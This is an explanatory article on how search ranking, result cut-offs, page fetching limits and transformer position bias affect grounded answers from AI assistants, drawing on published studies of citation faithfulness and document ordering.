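# How search rank and the limit on results read shape AI answers drawn from the web

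## From a ranked list to a written answer

A grounded answer is one that a language model writes from documents retrieved for the question, usually with citations. ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft Copilot and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's results all give grounded answers when a question calls for current information. Engineers call the method retrieval-augmented generation. A search runs first, some of what it finds goes into the model's input, or context, and the model writes the answer from that input.

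For most questions, the web holds far more than the model receives. A search engine ranks the pages, and limits determine how far down the ranking the model reads and how much of each page it sees. A source beyond those limits can't affect the answer, however good it is, except through what the model learned in training. Sources within the limits vary widely in how much they affect it. Whether reading more would change the answer depends on how the ranking and the limits combine.

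### The path of one question

OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks ChatGPT for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a receptor on immune cells.

The model first decides whether to search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when established facts are enough. If it answers directly, it reads no web sources for that answer.

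ChatGPT does search for the CCR8 question, but in its own words. It might send a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", read the results, and then search for "CHS-114 conference 2025", after one of the drugs. ChatGPT nearly always rewrites questions this way. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the data that ChatGPT streamed while it answered 80 questions, 20 times each, with two recent models in their fast "Instant" mode. In the runs where they could see the queries, ChatGPT never searched for the question as the user typed it. When the question was in Chinese, ChatGPT sent only English queries in about two thirds of runs, so it may never have considered a good Chinese page. Personal details can also change the query. In OpenAI's example, a user whose saved memories mention a vegan diet asks for nearby restaurants,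 and ChatGPT searches for vegan ones. Google describes a "query fan-out", in which the model issues several related queries at once. A question about a lawn full of weeds might produce one query about the best herbicides and another about removing weeds without chemicals, which favour quite different pages. Users can rarely see these queries, though Microsoft says Copilot's Sources button shows the exact query it sent to Bing.

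The queries go to a search backend, the index and ranking system that returns results to the assistant, which may or may not be a public search engine. Google's AI features use Google's own index and core ranking systems, and Microsoft's tool uses Bing. ChatGPT works with several search providers, and OpenAI names Bing as one recipient of queries from Enterprise and Edu workspaces. The same question can therefore return differently ranked results depending on the product, or even the subscription.

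A page must be indexed before it can be ranked. To appear in Google's AI features, a page must be indexed and eligible to appear in ordinary search with a snippet, the short extract shown with a result's title and address. The site must also be included in the AI features through Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. For ChatGPT, a publisher must allow OpenAI's crawler to access the site, and even then OpenAI does not guarantee placement.

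The backend then orders what is left. A result's rank is its place in the list the backend returns, with 1 at the top. This list can vary even when the question stays the same. When Jiang and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same question 20 times, more than 40 percent of the candidate pages appeared in only one run.

The system then applies the top-k cut-off, which lets only the first k results reach the model. If k is 10, the results at rank 11 and rank 500 both contribute nothing. Each query produces its own list, and a page that just misses the cut-off on one may rank near the top of another. This is one reason fan-out can bring in sources that a single search would lose. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic also let developers restrict a search to chosen domains or block others, and a blocked page stays out whatever its rank.

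The model may receive only a title, an address and a snippet for a search result. To see more, it has to open the page and fetch its text. OpenAI lists opening a page and searching within it as separate actions from searching, and supports them only in reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes page opening as a separate tool that a developer has to add. Claude uses it when a request points to a particular page or document, but not for open-ended questions that name none. The tool cannot read pages that a browser has to assemble with JavaScript, and it can cut a long page short. So the model may not read even the top-ranked page, or may miss a relevant paragraph that was cut off.

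A source that is never opened can be judged only by its snippet. Jiang and colleagues compared cited and uncited results within the same run and found that the cited ones tended to have longer snippets. A randomly chosen cited result has a longer snippet than a randomly chosen uncited one a little over 60 percent of the time. About one in six cited snippets ran to 500 characters or more, compared with fewer than one in fifty uncited snippets. This is a correlation, and the researchers warn that length may reflect the type of source or its place in the results.

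The text that remains has a position, which is its place in the model's input. Position often follows rank, but it can differ because the results of several searches may arrive one after another, and an opened page arrives later than the list it came from. A position effect is a change in how much a passage affects the answer when it is moved within the input but its content stays the same. Neighbouring passages also matter. A distracting passage is related to the question but does not contain the answer, and it leads the model towards a wrong answer.

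Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches citations to specific parts of it. Google's documentation for its Gemini models shows an answer about the Euro 2024 football final in which the sentence naming the winner links to Al Jazeera and the one about Spain's record links to UEFA. Many pages that the model received are not cited. OpenAI returns a list of every address consulted, which it says is often longer than the list of citations, and describes the citations as only the most relevant references. Unlike a page dropped at an earlier stage, an uncited page was in the model's input and may still have affected the answer.

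In agentic search the model writes queries, chooses which pages to open and decides when to stop, so it can repeat this process many times. The "Thinking" version of GPT-5.4 that Jiang and colleagues observed sent almost 12 queries per answer, over about three rounds. Its later queries were narrower, with the share restricted to a single website rising from 25 percent in the first round to 55 percent afterwards. Early results can therefore influence the answer both directly and by shaping later searches. In the CCR8 example, ChatGPT searched for CHS-114 after reviewing the first results. It might never search for a rival drug missing from those results.

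### What the settings limit

Reading depth covers how many results an assistant retrieves, how many pages it opens and how much of each page it reads. Developers who build on these models can influence reading depth, mostly indirectly.

Microsoft offers web search in three modes. In the mode without reasoning, the model passes the user's query directly to the search tool and bases its answer on the top-ranked sources, without multi-step planning. Rank influences the answer most in this mode because the model searches only once and works from a single list of results. Microsoft recommends this mode for quick lookups and timely facts. In agentic search, a reasoning model examines the results and decides whether to keep searching. In deep research, the reasoning model opens and reads many pages, which can take several minutes.

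OpenAI and Anthropic give developers finer controls, and these limit different things. Some count tokens, the word fragments in which models take in text.

| Setting | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| search_context_size (OpenAI) | How much text from search results the model has before it answers: low, medium or high | The exact number of tokens, sources and citations |
| return_token_budget (OpenAI) | Tokens of result content that the tool returns over a whole search run: the default, or unlimited | How those tokens divide among pages |
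| Web search context window (OpenAI) | 128,000 tokens of context, even for a model with a larger window | The number of searches and pages |
| max_uses for search (Anthropic) | Searches in one turn | Results per search, and their length |
| max_uses for fetching (Anthropic) | Pages fetched; no limit by default | The length of each page |
| max_content_tokens (Anthropic) | Tokens taken from a fetched page, with the rest cut off | The number of pages |

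None of these is a top-k cut-off. A max_uses of 5 on Anthropic's search tool allows five searches, not five sources. Each search may return many results or none, and failed searches count towards the five. Anthropic says that a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison can take ten or more. The tool's basic version loads every result into the model's input, while newer versions can filter the results first.

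Token limits are hard to convert into pages because page sizes vary widely. Anthropic puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF form at about 125,000. At those sizes, OpenAI's 128,000-token window would hold some fifty ordinary pages or a single paper. This is only a rough guide, because the two companies' models divide text somewhat differently. Setting return_token_budget to unlimited does not enlarge the window. OpenAI reserves that option for research that has to inspect many pages and "might otherwise stop" at the standard cap, so under the default a long search can run out of tokens before it settles the question.

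A model that is allowed to read more results may not read further down any one ranking. Three searches that return five results each may bring in as much text as one search that returns fifteen, but they cover only the top five results in each list. If the same few sites lead all three lists, the extra text comes from sites the model has already read.

### Three meanings of weight

A source's weight is how much it counts in an answer. Researchers measure weight by citation, by the text taken from the source, or by the source's effect on the conclusion, and these measures can give different results.

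Citation is the easiest to count, since the links are there on the screen. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, set it against a measure of supplied text, using 602 prompts put to ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity, an AI search service. For every cited page they could fetch, they computed a score between 0 and 1:

- 0.25 for similarity between the vocabulary of the page and that of the answer
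- 0.20 for shared sequences of two or three words
- 0.20 for the share of the answer's paragraphs in which the page figures
- 0.20 for repeated references, up to three
- 0.15 for an early first appearance

Perplexity cited the most sources, 16.4 per prompt on average, with a mean score of 0.06 per page. ChatGPT cited 6.9, with a mean score of 0.27. Google cited 12.1 and scored about the same as Perplexity. Some of ChatGPT's lead may be arithmetic, because an answer with fewer sources can give each of them a larger share of its paragraphs. A high score also does not prove that the model took its wording from that page, since two pages with the same facts in similar words would both score well. Still, Perplexity plainly did not draw more than twice as much from its sources per answer as ChatGPT did, even though it cited more than twice as many.

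Finding out whether a piece of information affected the conclusion requires an experiment. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) counts a piece of external information as influential if removing it changes the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The test records the answer with all the external information present, then removes one piece, holds everything else fixed, and samples the answer again four times. A piece that only reinforces what the model would have answered anyway therefore counts as having no influence. This is awkward for web search, because if five pages agree and any four would have been enough, removing them one at a time will show no influence for any of them, although the conclusion may rest on all of them together.

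Citation counts are a poor measure of how much a page shaped an answer, because models cite some pages that had no influence and leave out others that did. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives an example of the first problem, using the statement that Berlin is the capital of Germany. A model can produce this statement from its training, then find a document that agrees and cite it. The citation is correct because the document supports the statement, but it is not faithful because the statement did not depend on the document.

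Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether a model's citations could change while its answers stayed the same. Their model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then copied four words of that answer into another of the five passages, a plot summary of a Batman television episode, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary. Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citations for 9 to 15 percent of claims moved to the altered passage in this way. On passages from the wider web, the figure was 3 percent. The model was small and open, and it was required to end every sentence with exactly one citation, so we can infer little about ChatGPT or Gemini from these rates. Three search agents trained from the same model to find correct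 answers did no better, which suggests that training for accuracy does not by itself make citations more honest.

Pages can also shape an answer without being cited. *ProvenAI* (2026) reports a case in which a model had ten documents and had to say whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood shared a nationality. It answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents it should have. Removing the documents one at a time showed that seven uncited ones each shifted the answer or the set of citations, while one of the two cited documents had little influence. Counting links would have missed all seven. However, this is a single example, and a shift in the citations is a weaker effect than a changed conclusion.

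Someone who asks an assistant a question wants the conclusion that the available evidence best supports, researched as thoroughly as the stakes warrant. One sound result is enough to establish who won Euro 2024, and a longer search wastes time. One result may not be enough for a choice between treatments, and *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) singles out medicine and law as fields where an unfaithful citation can lead people to trust wrong information. Google says it sets a higher bar for sources on what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" queries, but that policy covers which sources it shows and doesn't settle how many the model should read.

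Much of the research on weight serves publishers rather than users. Jiang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both write for generative engine optimization, the business of making a company's pages more visible in AI answers. Publishers have good reason to care about being cited, but a user loses nothing when an answer cites only one of two pages with the same facts. Users are worse off when the assistant never reads a page that would have led it to a better-supported conclusion, and citation counts can't detect that.

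## A simple model of how rank, cut-off and position combine

Search engines had a version of this problem long before AI assistants. Clicks are easy to count but a poor guide to a page's quality, because people click more on results near the top. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback*, tracked searchers' eye movements and compared their clicks with manual judgments of relevance. They concluded that clicks are "informative but biased". A click on its own was hard to read as proof that a page was relevant, but preferences between results inferred from clicks were reasonably accurate on average.

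### How people read a ranked list

The standard click model separates how good a result is from whether anyone looks at it:

P(click) = P(relevant) × P(examined at that rank)

Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh (2025), in *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*, credit this model to a 2008 paper by Nick Craswell and three colleagues. They also cite eye-tracking research in which people looked at the first result in about 90 percent of desktop sessions. For a result with a 60 percent chance of being relevant, the model predicts clicks in 54 percent of searches if the result is at the top, and in 12 percent if it is further down, where perhaps 20 percent of people look.

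Researchers can estimate the effect of rank from ordinary click logs if they have an independent measure of relevance. For 8,439 searches on the travel site Viator, Petrov and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score how well each result matched the search, on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared the click rates of results that had the same score but appeared in different places. Click rates varied with position in almost the same way for results with excellent, good and fair scores, as the model predicts. But attention did not always fall with rank. Viator shows its results in a grid, and in the second row people were about 10 percent more likely to look at the fourth result than at the third. Studies of AI answers need a similar comparison, since a page at rank 1 may be cited because it comes first or because it is the best page.

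The people who score search engines use a rank discount, which gives less credit to good results lower down. Huo, Parry and colleagues (2026), in *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search*, write several common measures in one form. Each result has a value, such as 1 if it is relevant and 0 if it is not. The measure multiplies that value by a discount and adds up the products. The choice of discount makes a large difference to two equally good pages at ranks 2 and 8:

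| Discount | Credit at rank r | Credit at rank 2 divided by credit at rank 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, with γ = 1 | 1 / r^γ | 4 |
| Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) | 1 / log₂(r + 1) | 2 |
| Rank-biased precision, with ρ = 0.8 | (1 − ρ) × ρ^(r − 1) | 3.8 |
| Cut-off at 10 | 1 up to rank 10, then 0 | 1 |

The power law is a common guess at how human attention falls with rank. In rank-biased precision, ρ is the chance that a reader goes on to the next result. The last row works like a top-k cut-off.

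For agentic search, Huo and colleagues count documents in the order the system reads them. At each step, the system either reads the next document in a list it already has or runs a new query and reads the first result. The twentieth document it reads may therefore rank first in its own list. A page can be at a disadvantage because it ranks low or because the system finds it late in the search.

### From clicks to grounded answers

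Opening a page is the assistant's version of a click. There are two differences from human search. The cut-off is absolute, whereas a determined person can always scroll further, and a page can affect the answer through its snippet even if the model never opens it. A source's weight, here the chance that it affects the answer, is then:

W = C × [O × U(page) + (1 − O) × U(snippet)]

- C is the chance that the source gets past the cut-off.
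- O is the chance that the model opens it once it is on the list.
- U is the chance that the model uses what it has read, given the content and its position. It has one value for an opened page and another for a snippet.

Rank can affect all three factors. It determines whether the source gets past the cut-off, may affect which pages the model opens, and often determines where the text goes in the model's input. In some products, the system gives the model whole passages and the model opens no pages, so only the cut-off and the use of those passages matter.

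Consider two equally good pages at ranks 2 and 8, both inside the cut-off, so that C is 1. The numbers are invented:

| | Rank 2 | Rank 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model opens it | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of use if opened | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Chance of use from the snippet alone | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Weight | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35 | 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.075 = 0.11 |

The page at rank 2 counts about three times as much. Position accounts for only a small part of this. It lowers the chance of use by a quarter, which alone would give a ratio of 1.33. The difference in the pages' chances of being opened gives a ratio of 2.33, and the two multiply to 3.1. An experiment that gives a model the same documents in different orders would detect the effect of position but miss the larger effect of opening. For the same reason, shuffling the text before the model writes its answer would leave most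 of the gap.

The page at rank 8 also depends more on its snippet, which provides 60 percent of its weight, compared with 14 percent for the page at rank 2. A badly chosen snippet therefore does more harm to a low-ranked page, because the full text that could make up for it is unlikely to be read.

The cut-off can outweigh both effects. If only five results reach the model, the page at rank 8 has no weight. If the model's queries vary and the page is among the five results in half of the searches, its weight falls to 0.056 and the ratio rises to about 6.

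The formula simplifies by treating each page separately. A model that finds a clear answer on the page at rank 2 may stop there, so the chance of opening the page at rank 8 depends on what the earlier page contains. "Use" can also mean either that a page is cited or that it changes the conclusion. *How Do LLMs Cite?* examined the internals of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found that its decision to cite relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the document and the question named the same thing. That process could run separately from the one that produced the answer. The two kinds of use therefore need separate values of U, and rank may affect them differently.

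### Why transformers favour some positions

U can depend on position partly because of how language models are built. Nearly all of them are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each token draw on information from other tokens. Models that write text use causal masking. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that this means a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The earlier a token appears in the text, the more tokens can therefore draw on it.

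This gives early text an advantage that grows from layer to layer. Suppose there are three tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token's information comes equally from all three. The second layer combines the three equally again, but the second and third tokens now contain information from earlier ones, so the third token's information comes 61 percent from the first token, 28 percent from the second and 11 percent from itself. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in a network with only attention layers, under certain limits on its weights, the first token's share approaches 100 percent as the network gets deeper.

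Real models do not go that far, because residual connections also carry each token's own information straight through every layer. If half the information in the example travels this way, the shares after two layers are 32, 24 and 44 percent, so the middle token now has the least influence. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives this U shape mathematically for networks with random weights. The shape also appeared in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, and training did not remove it.

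Models also need position encoding to tell how far apart two tokens are. Many encodings weaken attention between distant tokens, which favours recent text. Wu and colleagues worked out how one such encoding counteracts causal masking. If m is how strongly the encoding weakens attention and t is the number of layers, the token with the most influence lies about t / (e^m − 1) tokens back. With m at 0.1, that is 95 tokens back after 10 layers and 380 after 40. Adding layers moves the point of most influence towards the start of the text, and a stronger encoding moves it towards the end.

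Researchers differ on how much position encoding contributes to the U shape. Chowdhury removed the widely used rotary encoding from the untrained Qwen2 model and found almost exactly the same U shape. This shows that the U shape doesn't need position encoding, but not that encoding has no effect after training. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares, and in an untrained model those vectors are random, so rotating them makes no difference on average. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, combined masking, residual connections and position encoding in one theory. They tested it on trained models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters by comparing its predictions with how sensitive each model's next word was to every token in the input. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the average error across 30 pairings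 of model and dataset was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a theory with attention alone.

Training data also affects position bias. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item in a list. Accuracy dipped in the middle of the list when the training examples always put the match first or last and the network had a position encoding, but not when the match was equally likely to be anywhere. If important facts tend to come at the beginning or end of training text, training may strengthen the bias that comes from the architecture.

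None of this determines the value of U for a search result. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured influence on the next word and left the link between that influence and finding facts for later work, and Chowdhury does not claim that the bias is impossible to overcome. Search results also may not be at either end of the input. Instructions often come first, and pages that the model opens come after the list, so all ten results could be in the middle.

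A U shape can also favour a low-ranked page. If the page at rank 8 were near the end of the input and this made the model a third *more* likely to use it than the page at rank 2, its weight in the example would rise from 0.11 to 0.20. The page at rank 2 would still have 1.75 times the weight, because the model opens it more often.

### Rank discounts for language models

A discount for language models could be steeper than the human ones or nearly flat. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, assume a steep one for AI shopping recommendations:

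log P(recommended first) = content score − λ × rank + constant

The larger λ is, the more each step down the list lowers a product's chance of being recommended first. With an invented value of 0.3, each step lowers that chance by 26 percent, so a product at rank 2 is six times as likely to come first as an equally good one at rank 8. This is the same kind of curve as rank-biased precision, with ρ at about 0.74. The factor of six is not a measurement, because it depends on the invented value and on a formula assumed in a theoretical argument.

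Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, fitted a discount to the answers of six open models. They argue that human discounts don't suit a reader that takes in all the passages together, and that the usual measures also ignore the harm done by distracting passages. Their own measure, UDCG, starts by giving the model one passage at a time and recording the chance that it answers instead of declining. That chance counts in the passage's favour if the passage contains the answer and against it if not. The measure then combines the scores of the k passages:

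UDCG = σ(α₁u₁⁺ + … + αₖuₖ⁺ + β₁u₁⁻ + … + βₖuₖ⁻)

u⁺ is the score of a helpful passage, and u⁻ is the negative score of an unhelpful one. Each position has its own weights, α and β, which the researchers learned from whether the models answered correctly. The function σ only converts the total to a number between 0 and 1.

They tested the measure on sets of five passages drawn at random from the top 25 results. On average, its correlation with answer accuracy was 36 percent higher than that of nDCG, the version of DCG that compares a ranking with the best possible order. But a simpler version that ignored position did almost exactly as well. For Llama 70B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the correlation was 0.661 with position weights, 0.665 without them and 0.560 for nDCG. Even precision, the share of passages that are relevant, did better than nDCG in all 30 pairings of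 model and dataset, so the human discount made the measure worse for these models.

That result suggests that U is nearly flat when the input is short, so rank would matter mainly through the cut-off and the choice of pages to open. The result comes from five-passage inputs and questions with short factual answers, so it may not hold for an agent with fifty pages in its context. It also does not contradict the steep discount that Jin and colleagues assume, because picking a winner from ten similar products is a different task from finding a fact that only some passages contain.

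The neighbouring passages had a clearer effect. Trappolini and colleagues gave each model one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. When the irrelevant passages were strongly rather than weakly distracting, Qwen 7B's accuracy fell from 88 to 79 percent, and the other five models lost 5 to 7 points. So U for a good page depends partly on what else gets past the cut-off, and the product formula leaves out this dependence.

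### When reading more changes the conclusion

The weights describe how much one page counts. Whether reading more pages would change the conclusion also depends on what the other pages say. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and 40 percent of the relevant pages on the web support the wrong one. Suppose also that each page the assistant reads is an independent draw, that all pages count equally and that the answer follows the majority. The table shows how often the wrong view wins:

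| Pages read | Rank unrelated to view | Ranking lifts the wrong view to 60% of every slot | Wrong view has 60% of the first 5 slots and 40% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% | 68% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% | 27% |

If rank is unrelated to the view a page supports, the only risk is an unlucky sample, and reading 25 pages instead of 5 halves it. If the ranking favours the wrong view throughout, reading more increases the risk, because a larger sample reflects the biased ranking more reliably. The assistant would also have more citations supporting the wrong answer. In the last column, the bias fades after the fifth result, and reading further cuts the risk from 68 to 27 percent. That is still well above the 15 percent risk when rank is unrelated to view, because the first five pages still count.

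A ranking could favour the wrong view without anyone intending it, for example if the pages that support that view are older and have more links, or match the words of the query more closely. New queries may help where a longer list would not, but only if their rankings have a different bias.

Real pages are not independent either, because many repeat the same press release or news report. If 25 pages contain only five original accounts, each appearing five times, the majority view among the 25 pages is the majority view among the five accounts. The wrong view then wins 32 percent of the time, just as it does with five independent pages.

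Unequal weights also reduce the benefit of reading more pages. Statisticians convert unequally weighted pages into an equivalent number of equally weighted ones by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of their squares. Under the DCG discount, 25 pages count as about 20 equally weighted ones. If weight fell by 26 percent with each rank, as in the invented example with λ at 0.3, 5 pages would count as 4.3 and 25 pages as only 6.7. When rank is unrelated to view, a majority of seven equally weighted pages is wrong 29 percent of the time, so an assistant with this steeper discount would gain little from reading 25 pages instead of 5.

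The least realistic assumption is probably that the answer follows the majority. A good assistant should not count a court ruling and a blog post about it as two equal votes. Sometimes one page settles the question, such as a correction, an official figure or a trial that overturned earlier ones. If 10 percent of relevant pages contain that evidence and rank is unrelated to it, an assistant that reads 5 pages has a 41 percent chance of finding at least one page with the evidence, and one that reads 25 has a 93 percent chance. Reading more pages therefore helps much more here than in a majority vote, provided that the assistant recognises the evidence and gives it more weight than the pages that disagree. An assistant that has only the snippets may not be able to tell which page contains the evidence.

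## Experiments that reorder a fixed set of documents

To isolate the effect of position, researchers give a model the same question and documents each time and change only the order of the documents. Suppose the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. One of five passages comes from a list of physics laureates and names Wilhelm Röntgen, and the other four cover related subjects without naming him. The model answers once with that passage in each of the five positions. If order made no difference, accuracy would be the same at every position, so researchers often report the gap between a model's accuracy at its best and worst positions.

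The model receives every document in full, so it doesn't have to search for or open anything, and only U can vary in the formula for weight. The design therefore can't show how rank affects which documents make the cut-off, which pages the model opens or what it searches for later. Xiao and Yu, who tested agents that choose what to open, controlled for these effects by also giving the agent the full evidence.

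Most of these experiments also score short factual answers as right or wrong, which misses changes in longer answers. Schilcher, Karasin and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Positional Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to describe a list of topics. When they reordered the list, the structure and coherence of the text changed, and some models rearranged or omitted topics.

### The U-shaped curve

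The best-known experiment of this kind is *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), conducted when models could take in far less text than they can now. It used 2,655 real Google queries that a paragraph of Wikipedia answers. Each input had 10, 20 or 30 passages of up to 100 tokens. One passage contained the answer, and the rest were the ones a retrieval system ranked as most relevant among those without it. The researchers tested MPT-30B-Instruct, LongChat-13B, and the shorter- and longer-context versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3.

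Accuracy was generally highest when the answer was at the beginning or end, and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower with the answer in the worst position than in the best. It got 56 percent of the questions right with no documents and 88 percent when it received only the document with the answer. With 20 or 30 documents and the answer in a bad position, it did worse than with none. Versions of models with longer context windows did no better than the standard versions on inputs that fit in both.

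The effect was much smaller in some models even then. MPT-30B-Instruct's best and worst positions differed by about 4 points, compared with nearly 10 for the same model before instruction training. The smallest Llama 2 model favoured only the end. Flan-UL2, an older type of model in which early tokens can also draw on later ones, varied by only 1.9 points on inputs no longer than those in its training. This fits the theory that causal masking produces position bias, but masking can't be the whole cause, because Flan-UL2 also showed the U shape on longer inputs.

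Later tests with longer inputs did not always produce a U-shaped curve. *HELMET* (2024) tested models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that they generally did best with text near the end. In long inputs, they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start.

### Why good rankings bring up distracting passages

Liu and colleagues moved one useful passage to different positions in a list of otherwise useless ones. A real search can return several useful passages or none, along with some that are misleading.

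In *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) scored each passage separately, as UDCG does, by the probability that a model answers instead of declining. They call this probability the distracting effect (DE) when the passage doesn't contain the answer. Hard distractors have a DE above 0.8, and weak ones have a DE below 0.2.

One of their questions is when the United States last hosted the Olympics. The right answer is 2002, when Salt Lake City held the Winter Games, and one of five passages contains it. Another passage lists the U.S. Summer Games, ending with Atlanta in 1996, and has a DE of 0.98 because it closely resembles an answer to the question. The model Qwen 2.5 7B answered 1996 when the relevant passage was second and the distracting one fifth, but 2002 when the researchers moved the distracting passage to third.

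A ranking system has the same difficulty as the model. It scores how well a passage matches the question, and the Summer Games passage matches very well. A better ranking system should therefore bring up more near misses as well as more answers. Cuconasu and colleagues tested this on 27 million passages from Wikipedia, with questions from three standard collections. They compared BM25, which matches keywords, with BGE, which compares meanings. They also tried each with a re-ranker, a second model that reorders the first 25 results. The table shows the share of questions with at least one hard distractor among the results:

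| Ranking system | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 37% | 51% | 67% |
| BM25 with re-ranker | 49% | 60% | 67% |
| BGE | 50% | 63% | 76% |
| BGE with re-ranker | 53% | 66% | 76% |

The re-ranker can only reorder the 25 results. By moving hard distractors up the list, it raised the share of questions with one in BM25's top five from 37 to 49 percent. The figures depend on the questions. With BGE and the re-ranker, 76 percent of questions from Natural Questions had a hard distractor in the top ten, compared with 45 percent of those from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The figures also depend on the model, since the researchers measured DE on Qwen 2.5 7B.

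### What happens when the whole list moves

Cuconasu and colleagues first repeated the older kind of experiment, moving one relevant passage among weak distractors. Qwen's accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, ranging from 79.0 to 82.7 percent with five passages. They then moved a hard distractor through a list of ten. Its distracting effect also followed a U, at 36 to 44 percent near the ends of the list and 28 to 34 percent in the middle, so it did more harm in the positions where a relevant passage helped more.

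Adding a hard distractor affected accuracy more than changing the order of the passages. Qwen's accuracy fell by 6 to 7 points on average when one was added to the five-passage list, while the best and worst positions for the relevant passage differed by 3.7 points.

For the realistic test, the researchers took the top five passages from BGE with the re-ranker, whatever they contained, and arranged them in five ways. The question came after the passages, so reversing the list put the top result next to it. Two arrangements used what they had learned about each model. One put the highest-ranked passages where that model made best use of a relevant passage, and the other put them where a hard distractor did least harm. The table gives accuracy in percent:

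| Model | Rank order | Reversed | Shuffled | Best places for relevant passages | Least harmful places for distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

None of these arrangements differed significantly from shuffling. The researchers attribute this to the two effects cancelling out. The top of the ranking contains both the relevant passages and the most distracting ones, so an arrangement that favours the top favours both. With ten passages the result was the same, except that one arrangement beat shuffling significantly, by 2 points, for Qwen with BGE and no re-ranker.

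Cancellation may not be the only reason. The Llama models were also less sensitive to position than Qwen in the controlled test, so there was less to cancel. For Qwen, the best and worst arrangements of real results differ by 3.2 points, slightly less than the 3.7-point gap in the controlled test. Rank order was worst or tied for worst in seven of the eight combinations of model and list length. Each difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the pattern is weak evidence that leaving results in rank order could slightly reduce accuracy when the question comes last.

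The choice of passages affected accuracy much more than their order did. With the passages shuffled, so that rank could not affect position, Qwen's accuracy was 51.0 percent on BM25's top five and 59.8 percent on the top five after re-ranking. Both sets came from the same 25 results, so the difference of almost 9 points came from which passages ranked high enough to be included. On the re-ranked results, accuracy varied by only 1.4 points across the five arrangements.

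*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) also separates the effects of rank and position, by estimating how much each document contributed to an answer. When the documents were in rank order, all the tested models drew more on the first ones. When the documents were shuffled, the contributions were spread evenly across positions. The models had apparently drawn more on the first documents because they were better, or because the prompt described the list as ranked. The researchers suspect that their inputs were too short for position to matter.

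Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. If a new order corrects 5 percent of the answers and spoils another 5 percent, accuracy stays the same, but one user in ten gets a different answer. Order decided the answer to the Olympics question, for example. *Rank4Gen* (2026) tested every order of the relevant passages for each question and found substantial differences in performance, even with no irrelevant passages in the input. Order may therefore matter for a particular question even if no general ordering rule helps. Stable-RAG is one proposed remedy that aims to reduce this instability.

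### Near misses and longer inputs

Whether the relevant passage's position matters depends on the passages around it. In *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025) placed a passage with the answer at every position among 5 or 10 passages of about 100 words. They used three kinds of filler: random passages, search results without the answer, and search results that might also contain it. They took questions from Natural Questions and from HotpotQA, where questions require facts from more than one page.

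With random filler, the three larger models showed no significant position effect. With near misses, the effect grew in all three. The table shows how each score changed when the passage moved from first to last place among five, on Natural Questions:

| Model | Random filler | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −1.16% | −12.45% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +1.95% | +6.81% |
| Solar 10.7B | −1.34% | −2.72% |

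A likely reason is that a model can find the one passage about the Olympics among four on other subjects wherever it appears, but when all five are about the Olympics, position can affect which one it uses. The researchers' attention measurements are consistent with this. Llama 2's attention followed the passage with the answer closely when the other passages were random, and less closely when they were near misses. The researchers warn, however, that attention may not explain a model's answers.

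Llama 2 did better with the answer early and Mixtral with the answer late, but on HotpotQA with five passages, Llama 2 did best with the answer in the middle. The results had no common U shape, so an order tuned to one model could make another perform worse. TinyLlama, the smallest model, showed a strong position effect with every kind of filler.

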